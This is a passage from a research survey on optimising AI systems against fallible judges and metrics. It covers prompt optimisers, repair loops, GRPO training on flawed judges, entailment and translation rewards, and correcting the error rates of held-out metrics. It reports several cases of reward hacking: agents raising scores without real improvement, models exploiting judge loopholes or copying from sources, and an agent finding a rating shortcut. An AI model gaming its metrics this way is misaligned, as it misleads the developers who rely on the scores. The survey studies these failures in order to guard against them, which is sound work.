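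The optimiser could also make an agent worse. A data-processing error had labelled some faulty contracts as compliant, including one that lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly flagged the omission, the judge marked its answer wrong, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions.

Wahi's largest set of test cases gave a better result. Wahi gave the optimiser 81 of the 100 cases and held out the other 19. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 and by 10.5 on the 19, which Wahi considers unlikely to be coincidence. But 10.5 points is only two cases out of 19, and rerunning the test with nothing changed could move the result by one case. The same kind of judge also graded both groups. Held-out cases can show that a prompt has memorised particular contracts, but a preamble that merely raises the judge's scores would work just as well on them.

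This report has one author and covers systems that nobody outside the company can inspect. All the models came from one family, most test sets had fewer than 20 cases, and each result came from a single run. A model also produced the reference ratings for 39 of the 54 software directories. Wahi noted failures as they came up, so the report is good evidence that they can happen, but it doesn't establish how often they do.

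Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured one of these problems systematically. In their main experiments, a small Qwen model proposed four new versions of its own instructions at a time, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of questions. Every question had a known answer, so the model could not raise its score by exploiting a judge's errors. The final score still exceeded accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of the proposals were real improvements, so many harmful changes could score well by luck when the set was small.

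Most of Wahi's test sets were close to the smaller size. With so few cases, a developer should expect an inflated score even from a perfect judge, and an imperfect judge adds its own errors.

### Do other measures agree that the outputs improved?

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) shows how a judge model's scores can diverge from human ratings. "Reward hacking" means raising a score without improving what it is supposed to measure. For five rounds, one copy of GPT-3.5 edited college application essays while another, the judge, graded them and suggested changes. The judge's scores rose well above those of human graders, who thought the essays had got worse by the final round. Both the judge and the humans found that spelling, grammar and punctuation kept improving, but their ratings differed on depth, detail and style.

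The same model also graded each essay without seeing the earlier drafts and comments, and those scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap between model and human scores was also not statistically significant when the editor and the judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds. So the judge's bias came largely from its shared history with the editor, and the model graded much more accurately without that history. The experiment started from only 23 essays, and the effect was weaker with GPT-4, whose later drafts the humans rated more highly.

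More recent studies have revised whole research papers, but with models instead of human graders. In *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026), Qwen3.6-35B reviewed 984 papers and edited them in response, for ten rounds. When the editor could make only superficial changes, scores rose for 36% of the papers and fell for 22%. With no edits, scores rose for 27% and fell for 28% because the reviewer's scoring varied, so the edits had a real but small effect. When the prompt allowed the editor to invent results, it mostly didn't, and the overall effect was even smaller. Hatzel and colleagues did not have people rate the edited papers, so nobody knows whether the higher scores reflect clearer writing or quirks in how the model scores papers.

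*AppliedScientist* (2026) reports a more favourable result from a system that can run new experiments as well as edit the text. The system's own AI reviewer gave 30 papers an average score of 5.37 before revision and 6.53 at each paper's best revision. The second figure is inflated because the same reviewer's scores determined which revision was best. But a separate AI reviewer, whose comments never reached the system, also gave rising scores. *AppliedScientist* concludes that the papers really improved. That is plausible, since new experiments can add substance, although the two AI reviewers may share some preferences.

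A task with known answers gives a cleaner test. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, Kim (2026) had a Gemini model convert images of tables into HTML, then revise each result seven times using a judge's score and list of errors. Kim used a fixed formula to score every version against the correct table on a scale from 0 to 1. The average of these scores fell from 0.792 to 0.772 for 476 financial tables and hardly changed for 272 tables from other documents.

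Repeated rewriting caused the decline, not the judge's advice. In a control run on 99 of the financial tables, Kim removed the judge's comments and just asked the model to improve its work, and the decline was the same. The loop always ran for seven revisions and had no rule for leaving a good table alone, so it damaged tables that had been right. Sage's loop, by contrast, stops as soon as the statement compiles and the rater approves.

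The judge was also bad at choosing among the eight versions. Always picking the best version would have improved the financial tables by 0.019 on average. Picking the one with the highest judge score left them 0.006 to 0.018 worse than the first version, depending on how Kim broke ties. On the other documents, the judge's picks achieved roughly a fifth to a quarter of the possible improvement. A judge that can tell good tables from bad ones in general may still be unable to rank versions of the same table, which are often very similar.

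### How much optimisation is a few rounds of repair?

Selection in these loops is mild compared with that in the experiments on over-optimisation. Suppose a loop produced six independent translations, an original and five replacements, and kept the one the judge scored highest. On the scale Gao and colleagues used, this moves the outputs a distance *d* of about 1.0, roughly half as far as picking the best of 100. Sage's average of one or two repairs per problem corresponds to a *d* of 0.4 to 0.7.

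Even mild selection inflates the judge's score, but it makes the outputs worse only if the judge scores bad outputs above good ones and the loop can find them. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the simplest case in which selection does no harm, where the judge overrates every candidate by the same amount and so still ranks them correctly.

Besides selecting outputs, a repair loop gives the model critiques that show what the judge rewards. A critique can lead the model directly to an output it would almost never have produced by chance. Wahi notes that limiting a prompt's length or the number of edits doesn't limit the change in behaviour, since a single line can alter everything the model writes. In the contract reviews, one change to the prompt more than tripled the pass rate. The calculation for six independent translations therefore gives only a rough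 lower bound on the pressure in a loop with written feedback, and no comparable calculation gives an upper bound.

Longer loops also give a system more chances to find a flaw in the measure. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an early version of *SpecBench* (2026), tracked agents that repeatedly revised code to score better on a public set of evaluations. After 10 steps, 26.4% of the optimisations had raised the public score without improving performance on a hidden set, and after 100 steps, 57.8% had. Those agents were optimising measured performance and not a judge of meaning, so the percentages may not carry over to translation. Still, Sage stops after at most five rounds, which may be one reason the outside judge's approval rate never fell.

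## What happened when models were trained on fallible scores?

Training on a score changes the model itself, while a repair loop only revises one output at a time. Training often uses tens of thousands of scored answers, so it has many more chances than a five-round loop to find outputs that score higher than they should. Researchers have trained models on judges of mathematical answers, counts of legal vocabulary, an index of good teaching, entailment models and translation metrics. In the worst case the model almost stopped answering questions, and in the best case people judged twice as many of its outputs faithful.

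### How a judge's verdicts change a model

Many recent experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method described earlier, which compares a group of answers, often eight, to the same prompt. A program subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores to get the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

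If the judge approves only one answer out of eight, that answer's advantage is about 2.5. If it approves seven, each approved answer's advantage is only about 0.35. If it gives all eight the same verdict, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. A mistaken approval therefore has the most influence on problems the model usually gets wrong, where it may be the only approval in the group.

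### Which flaw does training exploit first?

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether a developer can predict which of a judge's mistakes a model will learn to exploit. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The only reward came from the judges, which were language models that compared each answer with the correct one. A separate program also checked whether each answer was right, but its results did not affect the training. The researchers took from earlier work 14 patterns of answer that might fool a judge without solving the problem.

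Their prediction uses a pattern's exposure, which is how often the model produces the pattern multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. Each training step involved 256 answers, so the expected number of undeserved rewards per step at the start of training is 256 times the exposure. If 4% of answers follow a pattern and the judge accepts it half the time, that is about five per step. A developer can measure both factors before training. Lyu and colleagues did this by testing each judge on every pattern with 471 problems and sampling 4,000 answers from each starting model on problems of each difficulty.

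On its own, the model produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so the researchers planted them. They took 2,000 of the model's own correct answers, replaced about a quarter with answers that contained the flawed patterns, and fine-tuned the model on the resulting set. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. The researchers rotated these shares across three versions of the model, so a pattern that judges often accepted was common in one version and rare in another.

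The 36 main runs used seven judges. In 33 runs the researchers planted patterns: 21 trained on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and 12 on easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times. The other three were controls with hard problems and no planted patterns. A pattern counted as exploited if wrong answers that followed it and fooled the judge rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests. This happened in 12 of the 21 runs with planted patterns and hard problems, and in none of the others.

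In all 12 runs, the model first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern was the one the judge accepted most often in only six runs, and the one the model produced most often in only two. Doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation began. In the main runs, the model never exploited a pattern that started with fewer than 1.92 undeserved rewards per step. Without planting, all 14 patterns together would have earned at most 0.03 per step.

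A judge's average accuracy did not predict whether it would be exploited. One judge was 97.9% accurate, yet the model being trained exploited it in all three hard runs. The model that judge was fine-tuned from was only 93.3% accurate but was exploited in just one of three. The more accurate judge accepted two of the patterns on more than 60% of problems, while the less accurate one accepted them on 13% and 37%. An ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal this because it contains hardly any answers with these patterns.

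Newer judges can also have such flaws. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted one pattern on 84.7% of problems and almost never accepted the others. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each pattern on at most 1.5% of problems, and Lyu and colleagues did not train against it because they expected the exposure to be too low.

Difficulty probably mattered because GRPO scores each answer relative to the model's other answers to the same problem. Early in training, the judges with serious flaws approved about a fifth of the answers to hard problems and nearly two thirds of those to easy ones. An undeserved approval therefore had about 2.6 times as large an advantage on a hard problem as on an easy one. Training also makes a pattern less common unless it wins approval more often than the model's other answers do, which is much easier when most of them fail. However, the hard and easy problems also came from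 different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

The researchers then recorded predictions for ten more runs before starting them. In six of the runs, they planted only two patterns, which made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. In all six, exposure identified which pattern the model exploited first. The judge accepted the other pattern more often in four of these runs, and the model produced the other pattern more often in the other two.

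In the other four runs, the program automatically rejected one pattern, as a developer might after discovering a flaw. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the model would exploit first in three of them. In two runs, the rejected pattern was the one the model had previously exploited first, but rejecting it delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps before the model exploited another pattern. Exposure also helps predict only the first pattern exploited. In some runs, the model later switched to a pattern that the judge accepted more often.

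All this evidence comes from one very small model and known patterns, most of which a larger model might never produce. The clean control runs are reassuring about bizarre answers, but less so about NLI's bias towards shared wording, because language models often reuse the wording of their sources. That pattern would have high exposure even if nobody planted it.

### Scores that leave out what matters

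Some rewards go wrong without any unusual judge error because they omit the main thing developers want. Sahoo and Shenk (2026) tested an extreme case in *Better Call Reward*. They trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded it for citations, legal terms and length, but not for correct answers. Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0%, the level expected from guessing, to 7.2%.

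The model had mostly stopped giving answers. The share of its responses that ended with a yes or no in the required format fell from 90.0% before training to 10.9% afterwards. Accuracy among the responses in that format rose from 55.6% to 65.7%, but the second figure covers only about 35 responses, so the rise could easily be due to chance. The average response grew from 107 words to 193.

A length limit may explain much of the collapse. The program cut off every response at 256 tokens (words or parts of words), but the reward kept rising with length beyond that point. The prompt asked for the answer at the end, so longer responses could lose it, and the reward gave the model no reason to leave room for it. Sahoo and Shenk can't say whether the model learned to avoid answering or was cut off before it could answer, and they trained it only once. A test with a higher limit would help settle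 the question.

The result is weak evidence about a good semantic metric, because this reward showed no sign of validity. Before training, a related score based on the same three features already had a slight negative relationship with correctness. An ordinary validation test would have been enough to reject the reward.

That related score, the Confidence Theater Score, was meant as a diagnostic. It runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much a response looks like legal writing. Sahoo and Shenk recorded it during training and gave it no weight in the reward, but it still saturated. On a smaller test set of 84 questions, its values ranged from 0.44 to 0.99 before training. Afterwards, almost all were close to 0.99, and almost all the answers were wrong. The way Sahoo and Shenk had scaled the score made it depend almost entirely on length, the feature that training changed most.

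The Confidence Theater Score passes the random-number test for a diagnostic, but keeping it out of the reward did not protect it, because the reward used the same features. Its rising average correctly showed that responses looked more like legal writing, but the score could no longer separate good responses from bad ones. A count of the responses that contained an answer would have been far more useful, as would the early accuracy figures, which fell from 50.0% to 33.3% on the 84 questions within the first tenth of the run.

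Another of their diagnostics was independent of the reward but too weak to show whether the cited cases existed. It checked whether citations had a plausible form by requiring only that each party's name have at least three letters. All 12 case names that the program found in the trained model's responses passed.

Training directly on a diagnostic can also spoil it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning, after which the reasoning was a less reliable record of the model's shortcuts.

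### A metric with an absurd best score

A metric can include relevant information and still combine it badly. *The learner who does not learn* (Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz, 2026) introduces an index for grading lesson plans written by AI tutors. The tutor reads a description of a learner and plans five activities, making five choices for each, such as how much support to give. Tables based on educational theory score each choice from −1 to 1 according to the learner's circumstances, and the index is the average of the 25 scores.

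The index looked valid in an audit of 2,000 plans written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers had fixed the scoring tables in advance, and the scores varied plausibly and were lowest for plans that taught novices basic skills. Plans written by Qwen3-32B had nearly the same strengths and weaknesses, so the pattern was not specific to one model.

But the index scores each activity separately, as if the learner never changed. A plan therefore gets the highest possible score by repeating the best-scoring activity five times. Better scoring tables would change which activity is repeated, but repetition would still be optimal.

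The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 589 plans with the highest possible index. Because the model was trained to imitate finished examples rather than through reinforcement learning, it did not have to discover the repetition itself. The model reproduced the repetition in every plan, including those for 200 learners outside the training data. For one of the five choices, it gave all 200 learners the same option. The average score for that choice fell from 0.24 to 0.04, but the overall index still rose because of gains on the other four.

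Thirty-one people with degrees in education rated plans before and after the change, without knowing which plans had changed. For the 30 learners whose original plans had the lowest scores, the index rose from 0.05 to 0.42 while the average rating fell from 4.46 to 3.03 out of 5. Ratings of eight unchanged plans stayed about the same.

Repetition was probably not the only cause. The fine-tuned model also described its choices in stock phrases from the training examples, so the plans no longer mentioned the learner's situation. The design can't fully separate the two effects, but the revised plans that raters criticised as monotonous averaged 2.2, compared with 3.2 for the rest.

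Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz conclude that a valid measure may be unsafe to optimise. The principle is right, but their experiment is stronger evidence that optimising the index did harm than that the index was valid. Before training, raters gave the plans that scored lowest on the index an average of 4.46 and those that scored highest 4.39. Nine in ten ratings were a 4 or 5, so the raters may have been too generous to notice real differences. The index may also never have measured what they valued.

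Their most useful recommendation is to publish an example of an output that would get a perfect score, which developers can often work out without training anything. For an NLI score that checks entailment in both directions, such an example is easy to find, since an exact copy of the source should score close to the maximum. In a rewriting task, this would show that a model could score well by copying, although a copy of an English rule would still fail the syntax check if the output had to be a formula.

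Changing an index so that a known absurd answer no longer scores best may not be enough. In a second version of the index, the researchers assumed that the learner progressed during the five activities. Repetition was no longer usually optimal, but the fine-tuned plans still scored slightly higher than the originals (0.34 against 0.27), even though they were rated much lower.

### Rewarding entailment

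Summarisation offers the clearest case of a semantic metric being used as a reward. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* compared four versions of an 11-billion-parameter model that wrote one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. One learned only from example summaries. Another learned only from those examples that the NLI model accepted. The other two were also rewarded according to the NLI model's estimate of entailment, one with a strong penalty for departing from its original behaviour and the other with a weak penalty.

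The table gives the percentage of summaries approved by NLI and by people. Three people judged each of 100 summaries from every version and had to reject any summary with even a slight unsupported detail.

| Training | NLI finds the summary supported | People find it supported | People find it covers the main point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 63.9 | 27.3 | 61.6 |
| Examples filtered by NLI | 74.5 | 31.3 | 61.3 |
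| NLI reward, strong penalty | 83.2 | 39.0 | 70.6 |
| NLI reward, weak penalty | 94.7 | 56.6 | 78.0 |

Optimising an imperfect semantic metric doubled the share of summaries that people found faithful, and the version that optimised it most strongly did best. People also found the summaries more concise and more likely to cover the main point. An automatic measure of consistency that was not part of the reward rose from 41.1 to 54.8. These results are direct evidence against the strong form of the thesis, that developers should never optimise a noisy semantic metric. The autoformalisers FormaRL and ReForm later learned similarly, partly from judges' verdicts.

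The NLI metric still ranked the four versions in the same order as people did, but it became much worse at finding individual errors. Before training, NLI rejected 36% of summaries and people rejected 73%, so NLI could have caught at most about half of the unsupported ones. After training with the weak penalty, NLI rejected 5% and people rejected 43%, so it could have caught at most about one in eight. These comparisons are rough because NLI scored the full test set while people rated only a sample. But the researchers also inspected 39 summaries that most raters had found unsupported, and 28 contained small additions such as a name, number or job title. NLI had accepted most of those.

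The reward probably worked so well because it corrected a fault in the earlier training. The example summaries were the articles' opening sentences, which often include facts missing from the rest of the text. People found only 23.6% of these summaries supported by the remaining text, so training on them taught the model to add unsupported details. A model trained on better examples would gain less from the reward.

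Part of the gain also came from leaving out details. The researchers examined 60 cases where a change during training reversed the NLI result, usually from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them, the model had dropped a detail, such as where or when something happened. With the weak penalty, average length fell from 21.7 words to 17.7, and people evidently did not mind. But a version with only 220 million parameters cut its summaries to about half the length of the examples, which the researchers regard as exploiting the reward. Omitting a detail such as a location may improve a news summary, but in a legal summary it can reverse a rule if the detail is an exception.

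The share of the large model's words that also appeared in the article rose from 69% to 75%, but the average length of matching passages increased only slightly, so the model did not resort to copying long passages. Copying seems to be a greater risk with longer answers. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) examines models that write long answers from retrieved documents and are rewarded for sentences that the documents support. The documents almost always support sentences copied from them, so the reward encourages copying.

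GRPO makes this worse because it assigns the whole answer's advantage to every sentence. In one example, an answer earned the full reward even though one of its three sentences was copied and another was vacuous, and GRPO made all three more likely.

*Copying Is Not Grounding* proposes crediting each sentence separately and giving copied sentences no reward, however well supported they are. Wang and colleagues attribute this kind of failure to the way a score reduces many qualities to one number. Very different outputs can receive the same score, and training favours those that are easiest to produce.

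Copying a sentence keeps the output faithful to its source but sacrifices other things readers want, such as a direct answer to their question. An entailment reward can therefore improve faithfulness and still make the output less useful, and only a measure of something other than entailment would reveal this.

### Translation metrics as targets

BLEURT is a language model fine-tuned on human ratings to score a machine translation against a reference translation. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) used it as a training reward to test whether translations would improve or the model would learn to produce meaningless text that BLEURT overrated. BLEURT scores rose considerably, and human evaluators found that the translations tended to preserve more of the meaning and leave less out.

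Two years later, however, Yan and colleagues reported that models optimised for BLEURT can produce absurd translations with high scores. The two findings are compatible, because the result can depend on the model and on how far training goes, as the scaling laws for reward models suggest. So success in one experiment with a metric does not guarantee success in the next.

In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) studied what happens to the metrics themselves when they are optimised. They tested two methods milder than reinforcement learning. In the first, they used a metric to choose 80,000 training examples from a pool of 10 million. In the second, a model wrote 20 candidate translations of each sentence, and they used a metric to pick the one that agreed best with the others.

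Choosing training data with a metric seems to have helped. In English-to-Chinese translation, models trained on the chosen data scored higher on most of the nine metrics than a model trained on random data, and one choice of data improved all nine scores. But each metric tended to give higher scores to the model whose data it had selected, so the scores could not show which selection method was best.

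Choosing among candidates had a stronger effect. The table gives scores for English-to-Chinese translation, and higher scores are better. COMET is another learned metric, while chrF counts the character sequences that a translation shares with the reference.

| Metric used to choose | COMET | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.22 | 72.89 | 43.23 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 39.75 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 38.91 |

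Each learned metric gave its highest score to the translations it had helped choose, while the other learned metric scored them slightly lower than before. The fall in chrF is weaker evidence of harm, since a good translation can use different words from the reference. On the other three language pairs, both methods raised the scores on both learned metrics. Pombal and colleagues also cite earlier human evaluations in which choosing candidates with a metric usually produced better translations. Choosing this way therefore probably improves translations, but by less than the chosen metric's scores suggest.

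The same thing happened with LLM judges. When the judge Prometheus 2 helped choose translations from Chinese to English, the average score it gave them rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while their COMET score fell from 81.58 to 80.78.

Pombal and colleagues also compared COMET's scores for individual translations with human ratings, and found that COMET overrated translations it had been used to choose. Choosing with a different learned metric may not solve the problem. Choosing with BLEURT also distorted COMET's scores, probably because the two metrics were trained on similar data and make similar mistakes. The distortion was smaller than when COMET was used to choose.

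## What can a held-out metric tell us, and what spoils it?

A metric can be inaccurate even when it is kept out of training and repair. The NLI model in the Texas experiment would have scored some back-translations wrongly no matter how the researchers used the scores. Such errors make a single result unreliable, but they affect a count over several hundred results much less, provided researchers know roughly how often the errors occur.

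### From flags to rates

NLI flagged drift in 16.2% of the Texas outcomes with equivalent formulas and in 28.7% of the rest. These are not the shares of back-translations that really lost meaning, because NLI misses some losses and flags some faithful texts. Correcting for this takes two numbers. The detection rate is the share of real losses that the metric flags, which is one minus its false acceptance rate. The false alarm rate is the share of faithful outputs that it flags. The true rate is then

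(observed rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models.

Nobody has measured NLI's error rates on the Texas rules, so the table shows results under several assumptions. All figures are percentages except the gap, which is in percentage points.

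| False alarm rate | Detection rate | Lost meaning, formulas equivalent | Lost meaning, formulas not equivalent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 12.4 | 37.4 | 25.0 |
| 5 | 60 | 20.4 | 43.1 | 22.7 |
| 15 | 60 | 2.7 | 30.4 | 27.8 |
| 10 | 80 | 8.9 | 26.7 | 17.9 |

The estimate for equivalent formulas runs from about 3% to 20%, so without measured error rates we can infer little from the 16.2% about how many of those rules lost meaning. The gap between the groups varies less, and in every row it is larger than the 12.5 points that NLI observed. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) explains why. If the error rates are the same in both groups, the observed gap equals the true gap multiplied by the difference between the detection rate and the false alarm rate. An imperfect metric therefore understates the gap but gets its direction right.

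Under the same assumptions, a flag can't prove that a particular text lost meaning. With a false alarm rate of 10% and a detection rate of 60%, 1,000 outcomes with equivalent formulas would include 124 real losses, of which NLI would flag 74. It would also flag 88 of the 876 faithful texts, so a flag would be right only 46% of the time. Among outcomes with non-equivalent formulas, where losses are more common, it would be right 78% of the time.

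Flags can be worth following up even when most of them are wrong. A person who read the 162 flagged outcomes would find 74 of the 124 losses, compared with about 20 if they read 162 outcomes at random. The other 50 losses are among the unflagged outcomes, so a person can use the flags to choose what to read first but not to rule out losses in the rest.

### When the error rates differ

The correction assumed that NLI makes mistakes equally often in both groups. If the true rate of loss were 12.4% in both, but NLI's false alarm rate were 10% for equivalent formulas and 24% for non-equivalent ones, NLI would have flagged 28.7% of the non-equivalent formulas, as it did, and the whole gap would be an artefact.

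Some difference in error rates is plausible. Amrollahi and colleagues found that the 26 rules no repair method could fix tended to have nested conditions, exceptions, thresholds that depend on another quantity, or concepts missing from the schema. Such rules may well be harder for an NLI model too. The human check can't show whether they are, because the annotator compared each rule with its first formula, while the NLI model compared it with the back-translation.

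Fiedler shows that the correction can make a comparison much worse. Two language models judged answers to biology questions from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. Before correction, one judge, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower, because it was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Correcting both scores with the same error rates widened the deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49, because the correction multiplied the judge's bias along with the difference it was meant to recover.

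In mathematics, the two models were nearly tied, and the judge's error rates did not differ detectably between them. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Finding no clear difference in error rates is therefore not enough to justify a claim about how two closely matched models compare.

Optimising the metric will change its error rates. If a program retranslated each Texas rule until NLI stopped flagging it, NLI would have missed every remaining loss, so its detection rate on the accepted outputs would be zero. The correction would then put the true rate at −20%, which is impossible, like the 113% it gave in the earlier retry example.

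Training changes the error rates less completely, but the effect can still be large. In the summarisation experiment, NLI rejected 5% of the summaries after training. A developer who corrected that figure using NLI's detection rate from before training would conclude that at most 11% of the summaries were unsupported, while people judged 43% to be unsupported.

### Small human-labelled samples

To measure the metric's error rates, people have to label some of the outputs it has judged. Lee and colleagues call these labeled outputs a calibration set, and their confidence interval accounts for the uncertainty the set adds. In their simulations with 1,000 test items and 200 human labels, the corrected intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, while intervals built from the judge's raw verdicts almost never did.

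Two hundred labels still leave a lot of uncertainty. If the assumed Texas rates had come from 100 real losses and 100 faithful texts, the labels alone would add a margin of about 11 points either way to the 12.4% estimate. The margin on the 25-point gap would be smaller, about 6 points, because both groups share much of the error. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labels of each kind, then spending the rest of the labelling budget where the judge's errors add most to the uncertainty. For the 12.4% estimate, that would mean labelling more faithful texts, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from false alarms on them.

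A developer who can afford human labels could also ignore the metric and use the labels to count errors in a random sample. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge equally accurate on right and wrong outputs must be right at least 85% of the time before the correction can beat this plain count, even if the judge can grade unlimited outputs for free. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot replies, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

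By this standard the assumed NLI model is poor. A person who labelled 100 randomly chosen outcomes that have equivalent formulas could estimate the share that lost meaning to within about 6.5 percentage points. Using the same 100 labels to correct the NLI model's flags would double that margin of error.

Prediction-powered inference makes better use of a weak metric. The developer starts with the error rate in a random human-labelled sample, then checks whether the metric flagged a larger or smaller share of all outputs than of the sample. If the overall share is larger, the sample probably contained slightly too few errors, so the developer raises the estimate. A weight controls the size of the adjustment. At the assumed Texas rates, the best weight is about 0.4, and adding NLI makes 100 human labels as informative as about 125 without it. Because this gain is small, a metric this noisy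 is more useful for finding errors than for estimating how often they occur.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) derive conditions under which prediction-powered estimates are strictly more precise than the error-rate correction. But Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered estimates become biased if the share of correct outputs in the labelled sample differs from that in the set under test. The error-rate correction remains valid despite that difference as long as the error rates stay the same, so a developer can reuse old labels.

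Old labels don't help either method once a system has optimised the metric. Labelling a fresh random sample of the current outputs still works, because the new labels measure the quality of those outputs directly. If the metric no longer distinguishes good outputs from bad ones, the best weight for it in the prediction-powered method falls to zero, leaving only the human count.

Fiedler recommends that published results state whether the scores are corrected, how many human labels the correction used, and whether the compared systems shared those labels. Reports should also give both error rates for each system, with confidence intervals. If the judge is poor, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of looking for a formula that makes the results look better.

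### Spoiling a metric without training on it

A metric can lose its value even if it is never used as a reward. The legal-writing score saturated because the reward used the same features, and choosing translations with BLEURT distorted COMET's scores, probably because the two metrics were trained on similar data. Before relying on a held-out metric, a developer should check whether its features or training data overlap with those of any metric used to optimize the system or its outputs.

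Developers can also spoil a metric by using it to choose between versions of a system. Suppose a team tests 20 repair prompts, each with a true flag rate of 15%, on separate sets of 227 rules. By chance, the best-scoring prompt will appear to have a flag rate about 4 points lower than it really has. With two prompts, the error is a little over 1 point. Testing every prompt on the same rules shrinks these errors, since some rules are hard for all of them. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026), which describes agents that design training data, counts held-out results that guide a later revision as feedback from inside the loop, and requires a fresh held-out test for that revision.

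Developers can easily spoil a held-out metric at the last step before release by using it to choose what to release. *Auditing Discovery Claims* (2026) describes a repair loop that optimised against programs that predict how RNA folds. Its successes fell from 43 of 60 to 1 of 60 under a predictor kept outside the loop. If the developers had used that predictor to pick the final candidates, they would have discarded the evidence of this drop before anyone saw it. Holding the predictor out did not prevent the overfitting, but it let them measure it.

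*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) proposes an acceptance gate for agents that rewrite themselves. A program compares each new version with the current one on hidden cases and tells the agent only whether it accepted the change. The hidden score is still a target because it determines which version is kept, but a yes or no gives the agent much less to exploit than a number or a critique. The design also includes a separate final evaluation that the gate never uses.

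Finally, researchers can spoil a held-out metric by fitting it to the outputs it is meant to evaluate, as the Texas researchers may have done when they defined drift.

### A high score that hid a shortcut

Kucuk, Kelestemur and Tanrikulu (2026) report in *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse* that a metric failed and the checks that replaced it became targets. They wanted language models to judge whether scientists treat Bayesian models of the mind as descriptions of what the brain does or only as useful mathematics. An expert rated 251 quotations on a scale from 0 to 100, divided into seven bands. Within each band, a rater could choose the midpoint or a score 4 or 8 points above or below it.

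An AI agent then revised the instructions shared by GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a Gemini model. It made more than 50 attempts over twelve versions, working with 151 of the quotations and keeping changes that raised a combined score for agreement on the exact numbers and on the bands. The researchers held out 50 quotations for testing.

The fifth version scored 0.81 on the held-out quotations, the highest of any version. But about 98% of its ratings were at the midpoint of a band, so the models were hardly using the finer positions. This removed one source of disagreement without showing any better understanding of the text. Testing on held-out quotations did not expose this shortcut, because it works equally well on quotations the agent has never seen.

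The researchers started measuring the share of ratings away from the midpoint at version 8, when it was about 10%. From version 9, they required the agent to reject any change that lowered this share by more than two points. In the final version, 53.7% of ratings were away from the midpoint, and the held-out score of 0.76 is better evidence of agreement than the earlier 0.81.

A low midpoint share revealed a shortcut at version 8, but a high share now shows mainly that the prompt passed the gate. Models could pass it by scattering their ratings arbitrarily within each band. Another gate checked whether the positions within a band agreed with the expert's, but it allowed agreement slightly below zero, so it would not reliably catch such scattering. Still, both gates only set minimums, so the agent has less reason to exploit them than a score it is trying to maximise.

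The prompt's second fault was that it told the models which band to use by default and roughly how common each band was, so part of their agreement came from being given the expected answer. Removing these hints lowered the score by about 0.04. The expert found both faults by reading the prompt and samples of the ratings. An automatic alarm for drops in the score would have missed them, because both faults had raised it.

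With the final prompt, the three models rated 6,858 new quotations from 210 articles. They agreed moderately on the bands of individual quotations (0.76, where 1 is perfect), but their estimates for whole articles correlated at 0.96 to 0.97. Claude and Gemini rated quotations more than 4 points lower than GPT-5.1 on average. As with the drift rates, comparisons between groups were more dependable than single verdicts or absolute levels, although three models can share a bias that their agreement doesn't reveal.

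### How often can developers reuse hidden cases?

Even a perfect metric becomes misleading if a developer keeps adjusting a system to the same hidden cases, as happened with Hu and Tang's small question sets. According to *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), if a developer checks the score on *N* cases *i* times, the score's worst-case inflation grows with √(*i*/*N*). With a hundred times as many cases, the developer can therefore make a hundred times as many checks at the same risk.

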